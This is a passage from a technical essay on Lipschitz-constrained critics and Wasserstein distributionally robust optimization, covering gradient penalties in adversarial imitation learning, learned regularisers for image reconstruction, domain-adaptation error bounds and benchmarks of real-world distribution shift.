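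The reward can also be steeper than the critic it is computed from. Blondé and colleagues penalise the slope of D, the critic's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the expert, but the reward is −log(1 − D). To get the reward's slope, divide the slope of D by 1 − D, so a slope of 1 in D becomes 2 at D = 0.5 and 100 at D = 0.99. They argue that the agent rarely reaches such high scores, since an agent that copies the expert perfectly scores 0.5. The alternative reward, log D, is steepest when D is near 0, as it is early in training, and they suggest this is why it worked badly in their tests.

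### Training with and without the penalty

Blondé and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated robots from the MuJoCo benchmark, from an inverted double pendulum to a humanoid with 376 state variables. The agents learned from at most ten demonstrations, each thinned to about 50 steps. The expert's average return (its total reward from the environment per episode) ranged from 4,112 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, to 9,340 on the pendulum.

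Without a gradient penalty, the agents collected almost no reward. Spectrally normalising the critic helped slightly, and adding noise to the expert's labels helped much more, but the agents still fell far short of the expert. With the gradient penalty, they came close to expert performance, and the improvement was large on every task except the pendulum.

These agents were off-policy, meaning they learned partly from stored experience of earlier policies. They also fitted their value estimates to their own estimates for later states, so a sharp peak in the reward could spread into the value estimates and then into the policy. In on-policy training, agents reached peak performance with or without the penalty, which sped up learning on Hopper, Walker2d (a two-legged walker) and the humanoid but slowed it on Ant and HalfCheetah.

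Blondé and colleagues conclude that enforcing a Lipschitz reward was both necessary and sufficient in their off-policy setting. I doubt that it was sufficient, because of their own result for spectral normalisation. If the normalisation covers every layer, the raw score h has a slope of at most about 1. The reward −log(1 − D) equals log(1 + e^h), so its slope is also at most about 1 everywhere. The penalised critic has no such global bound and may give a steeper reward, yet it trained far better agents. Perhaps the normalised critic was too flat to give the agent much information.

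Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues later trained more than 500,000 agents for *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021). Blondé and colleagues summarise the results as showing that gradient penalties and spectral normalisation were always among the best methods, but that dropout, weight decay and a form of data augmentation could often match them. The two studies' results conflict on spectral normalisation, and those of the larger study weaken the case that an explicit slope limit is necessary. Blondé and colleagues reply that the other methods also limit the slope, though less directly.

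They also measured how often the slope of the critic D stayed within the limit in the states that the agents visited. Their indicator is 1 when the slope is at most 1, and exp(−(slope − 1)²) above that. With a penalty of weight 10 at points between expert and agent samples, the indicator stayed at about 1. With no penalty it was near 0. Penalties at points scattered around the expert's or the agent's samples gave values between 0.1 and 0.7, which would correspond to slopes of 2.5 and 1.6 respectively if the slope were constant. Agents with higher values of the indicator also earned higher returns. These results show that the theorem's premise about the reward can hold along the agent's own path, though an adversary may shift the states off that path.

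A zero-centred penalty, the GAN penalty closest to the W2 robustness term, worked poorly unless its weight was very small. The flattest reward isn't the most useful, because an agent needs some slope in the reward to learn to behave like the expert.

Blondé and colleagues propose multiplying the reward by a factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks the reward's Lipschitz constant and, they say, makes the method "provably more robust". If the factor is constant, every policy's value shrinks in the same proportion, so the best policy stays the same and a shift can still reduce its value by the same fraction.

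### Noisy observations

The experiments so far measured performance without any shift. In *Robust Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning via Local Lipschitzness*, Memarian, Hashemi and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when the trained agent's sensors become noisy. During training, they took ten gradient steps from each state to find the small perturbation that changed the critic's output most, and penalised that change. In a second version, they applied the same kind of penalty to the policy, using a divergence to measure the change in its distribution of actions.

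Their theory is meant to show that a Lipschitz critic leads to a Lipschitz policy. For a one-dimensional state, they bound the slope of the best achievable value by L/(1 − γC), where C takes the place of κ. For several dimensions, they require that a change in any one coordinate now affects later rewards at most C times as much as a change in the same coordinate one step later. This rules out some very simple systems, such as a cart that moves at constant velocity and whose reward depends only on its position. Changing the cart's velocity now changes the next reward, but changing it one step later is too late to affect that reward, so no finite C satisfies the condition.

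A Lipschitz value function does not guarantee a Lipschitz policy. Suppose the state s and the action a both lie between −1 and 1, and the value is s·a, whose slope never exceeds 1.42. The best action is 1 for every positive s and −1 for every negative s, so it jumps at 0. The best action has a Lipschitz constant of at most M/m if the value curves downwards in the action with curvature at least m > 0 and its slope in the action changes by at most M per unit of state. A bound on the reward's slope does not guarantee either condition.

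Memarian and colleagues trained agents on Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah for 15 million steps, then added Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the observations. On Walker2d, where observations have 17 coordinates, noise with standard deviation 0.1 moves an observation by about 0.41 on average. They compared their agents with ordinary GAIL and with GAIL trained on noisy observations, and presented the returns as graphs.

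Agents trained with the penalised critic outperformed both baselines under noise on all three tasks when the penalty used Euclidean distance. When the penalty instead measured distance by the largest change in any single coordinate, it brought no gain on HalfCheetah. Penalising the policy directly worked on all three tasks with either distance. The policies that reacted least to small perturbations also held up best under noise. These results fit the theory's gap between value and policy, since the policy penalty acts on the function that receives the noisy input. However, random noise is a milder test than an adversary, who would choose the direction of each error.

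### Regularisers for image reconstruction

A scanner measures an image indirectly, and many different images may fit the same noisy measurements y. A standard way to choose among them is to minimise a sum of two terms:

mismatch between x and the measurements + α·h(x)

The regulariser h should be low for natural images and high for images with artefacts. In adversarial regularisation, h is a critic with its sign reversed. *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems* (2025) explains that the critic is trained to distinguish good images from crude reconstructions made from real measurements. Training does not require matched pairs of the two. A gradient penalty usually keeps the critic's slope near or below 1.

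*Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* (2025) gives a reason for using a Wasserstein critic. Under certain assumptions, moving each crude reconstruction down the slope of an ideal critic reduces the W1 distance to the natural images as fast as possible. By the triangle inequality, no method can reduce W1 by more than the average distance it moves the images, and the ideal critic reaches that limit. However, *Explainable Learning Based Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2025) cites later work showing that a good approximation of W1 isn't desirable for this purpose.

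The Lipschitz constant limits how much the regulariser can alter an image. In the simplest case, denoising, y is a noisy image and the reconstruction x minimises |x − y|²/2 + αh(x), where h is the regulariser and L is its Lipschitz constant. At the minimum, moving x back towards y can't lower the total, so |x − y| is at most αL. With α = 0.5 and L = 1, the regulariser can move the image by at most 0.5.

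This doesn't make the reconstruction stable. Suppose natural images follow two equal bell curves centred at −1 and 1, and artefacts follow one centred at 0. An optimal regulariser is then −|x|, with slope at most 1. For α = 0.5, a measurement of 0.01 gives a reconstruction of 0.51, and a measurement of −0.01 gives −0.51. The regulariser pushes each measurement towards the nearer cluster of natural images, so a tiny change in a measurement near 0 can flip the sign of the reconstruction.

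If h is convex, such jumps can't happen in denoising, because two reconstructions are never further apart than their measurements, whatever the value of L. For scanners that leave part of the image unmeasured, a convex h isn't enough, and the whole sum has to curve upwards in every direction.

### Learning a regulariser over a Wasserstein ball

Leong, O'Reilly and Soh (*Optimal Regularization Under Uncertainty*, 2025) ask which regulariser h is best when the distribution of natural images is uncertain. They choose h to minimise its worst-case mean over a ball of distributions around the training distribution P. Multiplying an image by a positive number must multiply its score by the same number, and the region where h ≤ 1 must have volume 1. Without the volume condition, a regulariser that is zero everywhere would be optimal. With no protection against shifts, training on a finite set of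 images leads to memorisation, because the region can grow ever thinner and longer spikes towards the training images, which brings their average score closer to zero without reaching it.

For a W1 ball based on Euclidean distance, they prove that the worst case is

E_P[h] + ε·Lip(h)

so guarding against shifts penalises the regulariser's Lipschitz constant. The proof requires that the largest ball around the origin that fits inside the region h ≤ 1 also fits inside the region's kernel. The kernel is the set of points from which a straight line to any other point in the region stays inside it. Convex regions always qualify because they are their own kernels, and for them the result already follows from the theorem of Cranko and colleagues on convex functions. The new part covers some nonconvex regions.

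It doesn't cover the star-shaped regularisers used to favour sparse images, such as (√|x₁| + √|x₂|)². This function's slope is unbounded near the axes, but its worst case over a W1 ball is finite. As with the convex theorem, the formula is only an upper bound for images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

To show what the penalty does, we compare two convex regions of area 1 on data split equally among the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1).

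| Region where h ≤ 1 | Mean score of the data | Lipschitz constant | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond with corners on the axes | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 + 2ε |
| Disc | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 + 1.77ε |

The diamond fits the data better and has the lower worst case until ε reaches about 1.57. Beyond that, the disc has the lower worst case because it is the same in all directions.

Leong and colleagues computed the optimal region for the same four points, allowing nonconvex shapes and measuring transport by arc length around the circle. At ε = 0.01 the region consisted of narrow spikes pointing towards the data. The spikes widened as ε grew, and by ε = 0.3 the region was almost a disc. Spreading the four points' mass evenly around the circle moves it an average arc length of π/8, or about 0.39. Once the radius ε reaches that value, the ball contains the uniform distribution and the disc is exactly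 optimal.

They also show that, on a shifted distribution Q, the mean score of a convex regulariser trained on P exceeds that of the best convex regulariser for Q by at most W1(P, Q) times the sum of the two regularisers' Lipschitz constants. This follows from applying the usual Lipschitz bound once to each regulariser.

All of these guarantees concern the mean score of natural images, and none of them bounds the error of a reconstruction. A low Lipschitz constant keeps the penalty on an unusual but genuine image close to the penalty on ordinary images nearby, but it also limits how much an artefact can raise the penalty. If an artefact changes an image by a distance of 0.1, a regulariser with L = 1 can raise the penalty by at most 0.1.

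### Aligning features across domains

In domain adaptation, a classifier is trained with labelled data from a source, such as a hospital's old scanner, and unlabelled data from a target, such as the hospital's new scanner. A feature extractor φ turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, which the classifier takes as input. A Wasserstein critic estimates the W1 distance between the source features and the target features. Training adjusts φ to shrink that distance while keeping the classifier accurate on the source.

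The reason for doing this is a bound on the target error. Let labels be 0 or 1, let a predictor g map features to numbers between 0 and 1, and let its error be the average of |g − label|. Assume that every predictor under consideration has Lipschitz constant at most K. Write P and Q for the source and target distributions, and W for the W1 distance between their features. For any second predictor g*, the triangle inequality gives

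error_Q(g) ≤ E_Q|g − g*| + error_Q(g*)

The function |g − g*| has slope at most 2K, so its mean changes by at most 2KW between target and source. On the source, its mean is at most error_P(g) + error_P(g*). Putting the steps together,

error_Q(g) ≤ error_P(g) + 2KW + J

where J is the smallest value of error_P(g*) + error_Q(g*) that a single predictor can achieve on both domains.

Constraining the critic makes its score a usable measure of W but does not limit K or J. Dividing all features by 100 divides W by 100, but the predictor then has to be 100 times as steep to give the same outputs. So a small W means little unless training also controls K.

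J is the harder problem. Suppose source cats are at 0 and source dogs at 1, while target dogs are at 10 and target cats at 11, with both animals equally common. One predictor with slope 1 can label all four points correctly, so J = 0, but W = 10. If φ subtracts 10 from the target inputs, the source and target feature distributions match exactly and W = 0. But target dogs then have the same features as source cats, and target cats the same features as source dogs, so a classifier with no source error gets every target image wrong.

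J has risen from 0 to 1 because any score that is right for a source cat is wrong for the target dog at the same point. A different φ, which sends 11 to 0 and 10 to 1, also gives W = 0 and no source error, but classifies every target image correctly. The critic receives no labels and gives both versions the same score.

Alignment can also force errors when the classes differ in frequency. A predictor's mean output can differ between the domains by at most KW, and on each domain it differs from the true share of positive labels by at most the error. If the shares are p and q,

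error_P(g) + error_Q(g) ≥ |p − q| − KW

Suppose 10% of the old scanner's patients (the source) and 30% of the new scanner's patients (the target) have a disease. If the features are perfectly aligned, a classifier that makes no errors on the source flags 10% of the target patients, so it is wrong for at least 20% of them. Leaving the features partly unaligned would make a lower error possible.

If the same K-Lipschitz function of the features gives the correct label in both domains, J is zero, and the bound becomes a guarantee for every target whose features lie within W1 distance ε of the source. Nobody can check this assumption from unlabelled target data. With some target labels, one can instead measure W1 between labelled examples and forbid transport between classes. The target error is then at most the source error plus K times that distance, with no J term. In the cats and dogs example,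 the wrong alignment has a distance of 1 by this measure, and the bound correctly allows 100% error.

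## How much real distribution shift does such a guarantee cover?

The guarantee covers little of the distribution shift that occurs in practice. On images, the usual certified radius is smaller than an imperceptible change in brightness. In tabular data about people, most of the drop in performance comes from changes in how labels depend on inputs, which small perturbations of the inputs represent poorly. Robust training has helped in tests where the designers knew what kind of shift to expect, but it did no better than ordinary training on the broadest benchmark of natural shifts.

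### Brightness and pixel distance

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). If a new camera raises every value by 0.05, each image moves by 0.05 × √3072, or about 2.8 in Euclidean distance, which is about twenty times the usual certification radius of 36/255. Raising every value by one brightness level out of 255 moves the image by 55/255. Two levels move it by 111/255, which is beyond 108/255, the largest radius in LipNeXt's results. Shifting a sharp black-white vertical edge that runs the full height of the image sideways by one pixel changes 96 values by 1, which moves the image further still, by 9.8.

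We could enlarge the Wasserstein ball to ε = 2.8 so that it contains the brighter images. But no two images are more than √3072, or about 55.4, apart, so the larger ball also contains every dataset made by replacing any 5% of the images with arbitrary ones. A guarantee over this ball has to hold for both shifts, although most people would hardly call brightening a corruption.

The Lipschitz bound may also greatly overestimate the effect of the brightening itself. If a critic is linear and its weights form a random vector of length 1, raising every value by 0.05 typically changes the score by about 0.05, because the positive and negative weights mostly cancel. The bound allows a change 55 times as large, because it has to cover the direction in which the score changes fastest.

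Measuring distance differently doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the distance between two images is the largest change in any single value, the brighter image is only 0.05 away. But the same linear critic then has a Lipschitz constant of about 44 (the sum of its absolute weights), so the bound on the change in score only falls from 2.8 to 2.2. A much smaller bound requires a distance that treats brightening as a small change relative to others, and a critic whose score changes little when an image is brightened. In the extreme case, a distance that ignores average brightness is zero between the two images, and only critics that also ignore average brightness have a finite Lipschitz constant.

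### Changes in labels and in subgroup shares

A shift can change how labels depend on the inputs without changing the inputs themselves. Suppose that 30% of people with a certain job and education earn more than 50,000 dollars in one region, and only 10% do in another. If the adversary can't change labels, the second region is outside the ball at any radius, because the share of high earners differs. If flipping a label counts as a distance of 1, the second region is at a distance of 0.2. But a ball of that radius also contains every other way to flip a fifth of the labels, and nothing in the first region's data shows which flips to expect.

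*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) traces such changes to missing variables. For instance, disease rates among patients with identical records may depend on diet, exercise and smoking, which the records leave out. Images are less affected because people label them from their pixels, so the same picture usually gets the same label everywhere. For tables, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) points out that the source data may reveal little about the target.

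Changes in the mix of subgroups fit the ball badly for another reason. Suppose 90% of a hospital's patients belong to a group at 0 and 10% to a group at 10, and the shares change to 80% and 20%. A tenth of the mass moves a distance of 10, so W1 is 1, the same as if every patient had moved by 1, although no new kind of patient has appeared. The KL divergence of the new mix from the old is only 0.044. If every patient's measurements instead drift by 0.01, W1 is 0.01 and the KL divergence is infinite.

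### Choosing the radius

Practitioners choose a radius with one of two aims, which lead to very different values. One aim is to cover the sampling error of n training samples. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. For data in d dimensions, with d greater than two, the general theory calls for a radius of order n^(−1/d), as in Xie and colleagues' tests. For CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, going from 50,000 images to 5 million would lower n^(−1/d) by 0.15%. For linear models and some other structured classes, a radius of order 1/√n is enough, and the same increase in data would lower 1/√n by a factor of ten.

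The other aim is to cover a lasting shift. A new scanner darkens its images by the same amount however many images we collect from the old one. If the radius shrinks as the data grow, DRO approaches ordinary training, but the shift doesn't shrink. Li and colleagues therefore describe DRO with a vanishing radius as a tool against overfitting. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, draw the same distinction and hold the radius fixed for adversarial training, since an attacker's power doesn't depend on the size of the training set.

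Cross-validation on held-out training data serves the first aim, because it favours the radius that works best on P. Choosing a radius for a lasting shift requires data from elsewhere, such as the distances between several hospitals' past records. Those distances are hard to estimate in high dimensions. Two samples of 1,000 points from the same 100-dimensional normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, are more than 10 apart in W1, and a real shift of 1 would barely change that measured distance.

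### Bounds for a given target distribution

Most theory about DRO bounds either the loss on P or the worst loss over the ball. Li and colleagues instead fix a target distribution Q and bound the excess loss there, meaning the trained model's expected loss under Q minus the lowest that any allowed model could achieve under Q. Let W be the W1 distance between P and Q, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the data. Their bounds for three methods, which hold with high probability for bounded data and losses, are:

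| Method | Cost of the shift | Cost of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | LW | 0 |
| DRO with radius ε | L · max(W − ε, 0) | Λ(ε) |
| Robust satisficing with tolerance t | kW | t |

Each bound also includes a sampling error of order 1/√n and the difference between the lowest achievable losses on P and on Q. Λ(ε) is the most that an adversary with radius ε can add to the loss of the best model for P. Robust satisficing, a newer method, needs no radius. Among models whose training loss is at most t above the minimum, it selects the one whose loss grows most slowly as the distribution moves away from the training data. That loss grows by at most k per unit of W1, and Li and colleagues cite a proof that k never exceeds L.

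In the DRO bound, a larger radius brings the ball closer to Q but increases Λ(ε). Until the ball reaches Q, each extra unit of radius reduces the term for the remaining distance by L and increases Λ(ε) by at most L. The total therefore falls or stays level up to ε = W and cannot fall after that, so the best radius for the bound is W, the true size of the shift.

At that radius the bound is Λ(W) plus the shared terms. With unlimited data, ordinary training has the same bound once we use the exact worst case for both methods, so the bound isn't the advantage over ordinary training that Li and colleagues present it as. This is because ordinary training then finds the best model for P, and by the definition of Λ, a shift of W can't add more than Λ(W) to that model's loss. If the Lipschitz bound is exact, Λ(ε) equals εL and DRO doesn't even improve on LW.

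An example from Li and colleagues shows this. A decision x between 0 and 1 has the loss |1 − xz|, and all the training data sit at z = 1, so ordinary training picks x = 1. The worst-case loss over a ball of radius ε is 1 − x + εx. For ε below 1, this is lowest at x = 1, so DRO picks the same decision as ordinary training. For ε above 1, DRO picks x = 0. Robust satisficing picks x = 1 − t. The table gives the excess loss when all the data move to a new value of z, with ε = 0.5 and t = 0.6.

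| New value of z | Ordinary training and DRO | DRO bound | Robust satisficing | Satisficing bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

Satisficing gives up 0.6 when nothing changes and gains a lot when the shift is large. DRO with this radius does nothing.

The same thing happens in the newsvendor problem, where a shop pays a cost for each unsold item and a higher one for each item it runs short of. An adversary with a W1 budget of ε can move a tiny share of the demand extremely high, which adds ε times the shortage cost to the expected loss however much the shop has ordered. Since this penalty doesn't depend on the order size, the robust order is the same as the ordinary one.

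*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) bounds the excess loss of neural-network regression under every distribution Q in a ball of radius ε. The bound is the excess worst-case loss plus 4εK, where K is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. More data shrinks the first term, at best slowly (the paper's rate for ten inputs and a twice-smooth target function is about n^(−1/13)), but not the second. As with Leong and colleagues' regularisers, limiting the slope provides a guarantee even without robust training. An ordinary estimator satisfies a bound of the same form if its slope and that of the competing functions are at most 1. The proof again applies the Lipschitz bound twice, here adding at most 2εK each time.

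### Tests on constructed shifts

In many experiments, the researchers build the shift themselves in a form that the robust method can anticipate. *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) tests several robust methods on a least-squares problem whose matrix, A₀ + ξA₁, depends on an uncertain number ξ. At test time ξ comes from an interval centred on 0, and the experiment widens that interval up to elevenfold. All the robust methods had a much lower test loss than ordinary training. The formula for the expected loss explains why. For a fitted vector θ and a target vector b, it is

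|A₀θ − b|² + E[ξ²] · |A₁θ|²

Widening the interval elevenfold multiplies E[ξ²] by 121, so any method that keeps |A₁θ| small will do well.

Li and colleagues tested what happens when the guess about the shift is wrong. Their shop sells two products, each with an average demand of 50 and a standard deviation of 2. Running short costs 3 per item for the first product and 5 for the second. Because the full W1 ball would have changed nothing, they let the adversary move only the average demand, not the shape of the distribution.

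When the methods were given the correct size of the shift but not its direction, DRO had lower losses overall than satisficing across 500 random directions. Satisficing also did worse overall than ordinary training. DRO's results varied with the direction because it orders more of the second product. It gained when demand for that product rose and could lose when demand for the first rose. The gains were larger than the losses because shortages of the second product cost more.

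They then revealed the direction of the shift but misstated its size, with guesses ranging from a third of the true shift to four times it. The true shift was 16 items, or eight standard deviations. If demand rose mainly for the second product, both robust methods could beat ordinary training even when the guess was far too small. If it rose mainly for the first, satisficing got worse quickly as the guess grew, and DRO also fell behind at large overestimates.

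A larger problem involved ten stores that order stock in advance and can later ship items to each other or place emergency orders at 30 per item. Average demand started at 20 per store, and the shift had a total length of 4, or about 1.3 items per store if spread evenly. Again, underestimating the shift was fairly safe, and both robust methods generally had lower costs than ordinary training. Overestimating it was risky. When advance orders cost 5 per item, DRO overstocked the stores and cost far more than satisficing or ordinary training. When they cost 20, DRO ordered less, and satisficing cost more than DRO.

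Bouyamourn (2026), in *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts*, applies Wasserstein DRO to a different decision, where to run an experiment whose results should hold for a later population. If the effect of a treatment is an L-Lipschitz function of a site's observed characteristics, the squared error of the estimated average effect is at most

L² · W1(chosen sites, later population)² + sampling variance

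The method picks the sites that minimise the largest such distance over a family of shifted populations. Unobserved characteristics add another distance to the bound, and no choice based on observed data can directly control this added distance.

One test used data from the Tennessee STAR experiment, which measured the effect of small classes in 75 schools. Each method chose among 40 schools. Bouyamourn then shifted the other 35 toward greater disadvantage on an index based mainly on free school lunches and minority enrolment. The table gives the average error in test-score points.

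| Size of the shift, in standard deviations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.40 | 1.22 | 2.21 | 2.61 |
| Best of five other methods | 0.37 | 1.38 | 4.15 | 6.11 |
| Random choice | 1.63 | 4.18 | 7.30 | 9.12 |

The robust choice adds almost no error when there is no shift, and at a shift of three standard deviations its error is less than half that of the best competing method. But Bouyamourn gave only this method the direction of the shift in advance, says this was a structural advantage, and calls for further tests in which the assumed direction is wrong.

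The second test used a study of microcredit in 81 pairs of Moroccan villages, from which each method chose six. The later population gave more weight to villages with poor market prospects. A moderate reweighting changed the average effect on profits from a gain of about 2,000 dirhams a year to a loss of 723. The best of the other methods had an error of 2,517 dirhams, and the robust choice reduced this only to 2,181, still three times the size of the effect. With a stronger reweighting, the improvement was much larger, from 3,611 to 1,660.

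The Moroccan results also show how loosely W1 tracks the error. Without any reweighting, the method that chose villages furthest from the population, at a distance of 2.28, had an error of only 244 dirhams. Another method chose villages at a distance of 1.25 and had an error of 2,073 dirhams. This is consistent with the bound, which covers every L-Lipschitz effect, not just the actual one.

### Tests on natural shifts

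Wasserstein DRO helped in a test on real electricity data. Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, compared it with ordinary training, DRO over a KL ball, and DRO over their own uncertainty set. Their set contains the distributions that a diffusion model can generate while fitting the training data to within a given loss. Unlike the KL ball, it can include distributions that put weight on points outside the training sample. The task was to predict renewable energy. The table gives the mean squared error and Wasserstein distance for six of their test sets, and the averages in the last row also cover other test sets.

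| Test set | Distance | Ordinary | Wasserstein | KL | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern California, 2022 | 0.024 | 0.0183 | 0.0073 | 0.0086 | 0.0047 |
| Northern California, 2021 | 0.121 | 0.0238 | 0.0121 | 0.0112 | 0.0054 |
| Great Britain, 2022 | 0.126 | 0.0360 | 0.0245 | 0.0197 | 0.0105 |
| Great Britain, 2021 | 0.136 | 0.0340 | 0.0229 | 0.0181 | 0.0094 |
| Queensland, 2022 | 0.278 | 0.0667 | 0.0557 | 0.0379 | 0.0192 |
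| Queensland, 2021 | 0.305 | 0.0696 | 0.0574 | 0.0377 | 0.0186 |
| Average | – | 0.0450 | 0.0342 | 0.0288 | 0.0163 |

On average, the Wasserstein ball reduced the error by 24%, the KL ball by 36% and the diffusion set by 64%. The Wasserstein ball did better than the KL ball only on the nearest test set. Its weaker average result may come partly from the solution method, since Wen and Yang describe the usual approximations to Wasserstein DRO as too conservative.

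Wen and Yang observe that every method does better on test sets at a smaller distance, which is broadly true but has exceptions. Northern California in 2021 and Great Britain in 2022 are almost equally far away, yet the Wasserstein-trained model's error was twice as large in Britain. Every method also did better on Great Britain in 2021 than in 2022, although the 2021 data are further away.

Benchmarks that cover many shifts are less favourable to robust methods. Liu, Wang and colleagues built WhyShift from US census records and traffic data, mostly by training in one place and testing in another. They ran 22 methods, including several robust ones, with 200 settings each. To find out why accuracy fell, they compared the two populations on inputs that occur in both. Any change in a model's accuracy on these shared inputs must come from a change in the relation between input and label. The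 table shows how much of each loss came from this change for a tree-based model.

| Task and shift | Accuracy lost, in points | Share due to a changed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% |
| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
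| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, younger to older Californians (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% |

Among 169 pairs of places where accuracy fell by more than eight points, a change in the relation between inputs and labels explained over half of the drop in 87% of the pairs. The researchers had to construct a shift between age groups to get a large drop from a change in the inputs alone.

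No method did best on every shift, the ranking changed from one shift to the next, and the results of DRO depended heavily on its settings. Accuracy in the source was also a poor predictor of accuracy in the target when the relation changed. It explained only 4% of the variation across methods and settings between California and Oregon, compared with 84% for the constructed shift between age groups. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a later version by the same researchers published in 2026, extended the benchmark to 45 methods and 172 pairs from eight datasets. The robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. This result covers robust methods in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a Wasserstein ball.

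In the one case examined closely, better data helped more than a different algorithm. Adding a census variable on people's ability to speak English cut the loss between California and Puerto Rico from 10.3 points to 2.1. Even a small validation set from the target distribution helped considerably.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) covers 15 tasks and 19 types of model, including DRO models. A model's accuracy on the original distribution and the change in label frequencies together explain 99% of the variance in accuracy after the shift. The choice of training method can therefore explain little of that variance, except through its effect on original accuracy. Guarantees over Wasserstein balls with fixed labels also fail to cover changes in label frequencies, because those balls don't allow them.

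Kolesnikov (2023) reached a similar conclusion for regression using Wild-Tab, a benchmark of three industrial datasets on subjects such as weather and power consumption. Ordinary training performed about as well as ten methods designed to handle new distributions.

The experiments in this section test classifiers, regressions, stock orders and the choice of sites, but not GAN critics. Memarian and colleagues come closer by testing imitation learners with noisy sensors, but they measured how well the agent performed, not how far the critic's scores moved.

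### Uncertainty sets that may fit better

One response is to stop measuring how far the data move and measure how much the losses change. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) include a distribution Q in the uncertainty set if

E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ] ≤ ε for the loss ℓ of every available decision

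where P is the training sample. (They also limit the mean square of the data.) This is a one-sided version of Husain's choice F = H, with losses in place of critics. If no available model reacts to brightness, brightening the images costs nothing, however far it moves them in pixel distance.

A radius of order 1/√n is enough, up to logarithmic factors, instead of n^(−1/d), because only the average losses on the sample need to be close to the true ones. Fang and colleagues show that this still holds for some heavy-tailed, incomplete or contaminated data, and for data in which each observation depends on the one before. They report strong results on choosing how much stock to order under heavy-tailed demand and on regression with outliers.

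For a lasting shift, the difficulty is choosing ε. The set contains the target distribution only if ε is at least the largest increase in loss that the shift causes for any available decision, which is hard to know without target data. A shift that adds 1 to the loss of every decision lies outside a set with ε = 0.5, even though it doesn't change which decision is best.

Another approach combines reweighting with transport. Birrell and Shen study sets based on the divergence

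inf over η of { D_f(η‖P) + C(η, Q) }

where C is a transport cost. As in Birrell and colleagues' two-stage formula for GANs, the adversary first reweights the training points, which turns P into η, and then moves them to reach Q. Take the hospital whose patient groups change from 90% and 10% to 80% and 20%, and let every patient's measurements drift by 0.01 as well. The KL divergence is infinite and W1 is about 1, but the combined divergence, with KL for D_f and W1 for C, is at most 0.044 + 0.01 = 0.054. A small set of this kind can therefore contain the shift without letting the adversary move a tenth of the patients anywhere within a distance of 10.

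With KL as the f-divergence, the worst-case expected loss over a set of radius ε is

inf over λ > 0 of { λε + λ log E_P[exp(ℓ_λ(x)/λ)] }

Here ℓ_λ(x) is the highest value of ℓ(y) − λc(x, y) over all destinations y, where c(x, y) is the cost of moving x to y. This is the inner term of the dual formula for the Wasserstein ball. The exponential gives more weight to the samples that the adversary can damage most. Birrell and Shen also allow costs that are zero within a distance δ and rise beyond it, so every input can change slightly at zero cost. They prove that, as the training sample grows, the lowest worst-case loss on it approaches the true value, even when the radius stays fixed.

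In their classification results, the transport cost still rules out label changes, but reweighting can change how common each class is. It can also change the relation between input and label, but only where examples with different labels are already close together. If everyone in the Californian data with a certain record or a similar one earns more than 50,000 dollars, no small set of this kind contains a distribution for Puerto Rico in which people with that record earn less.
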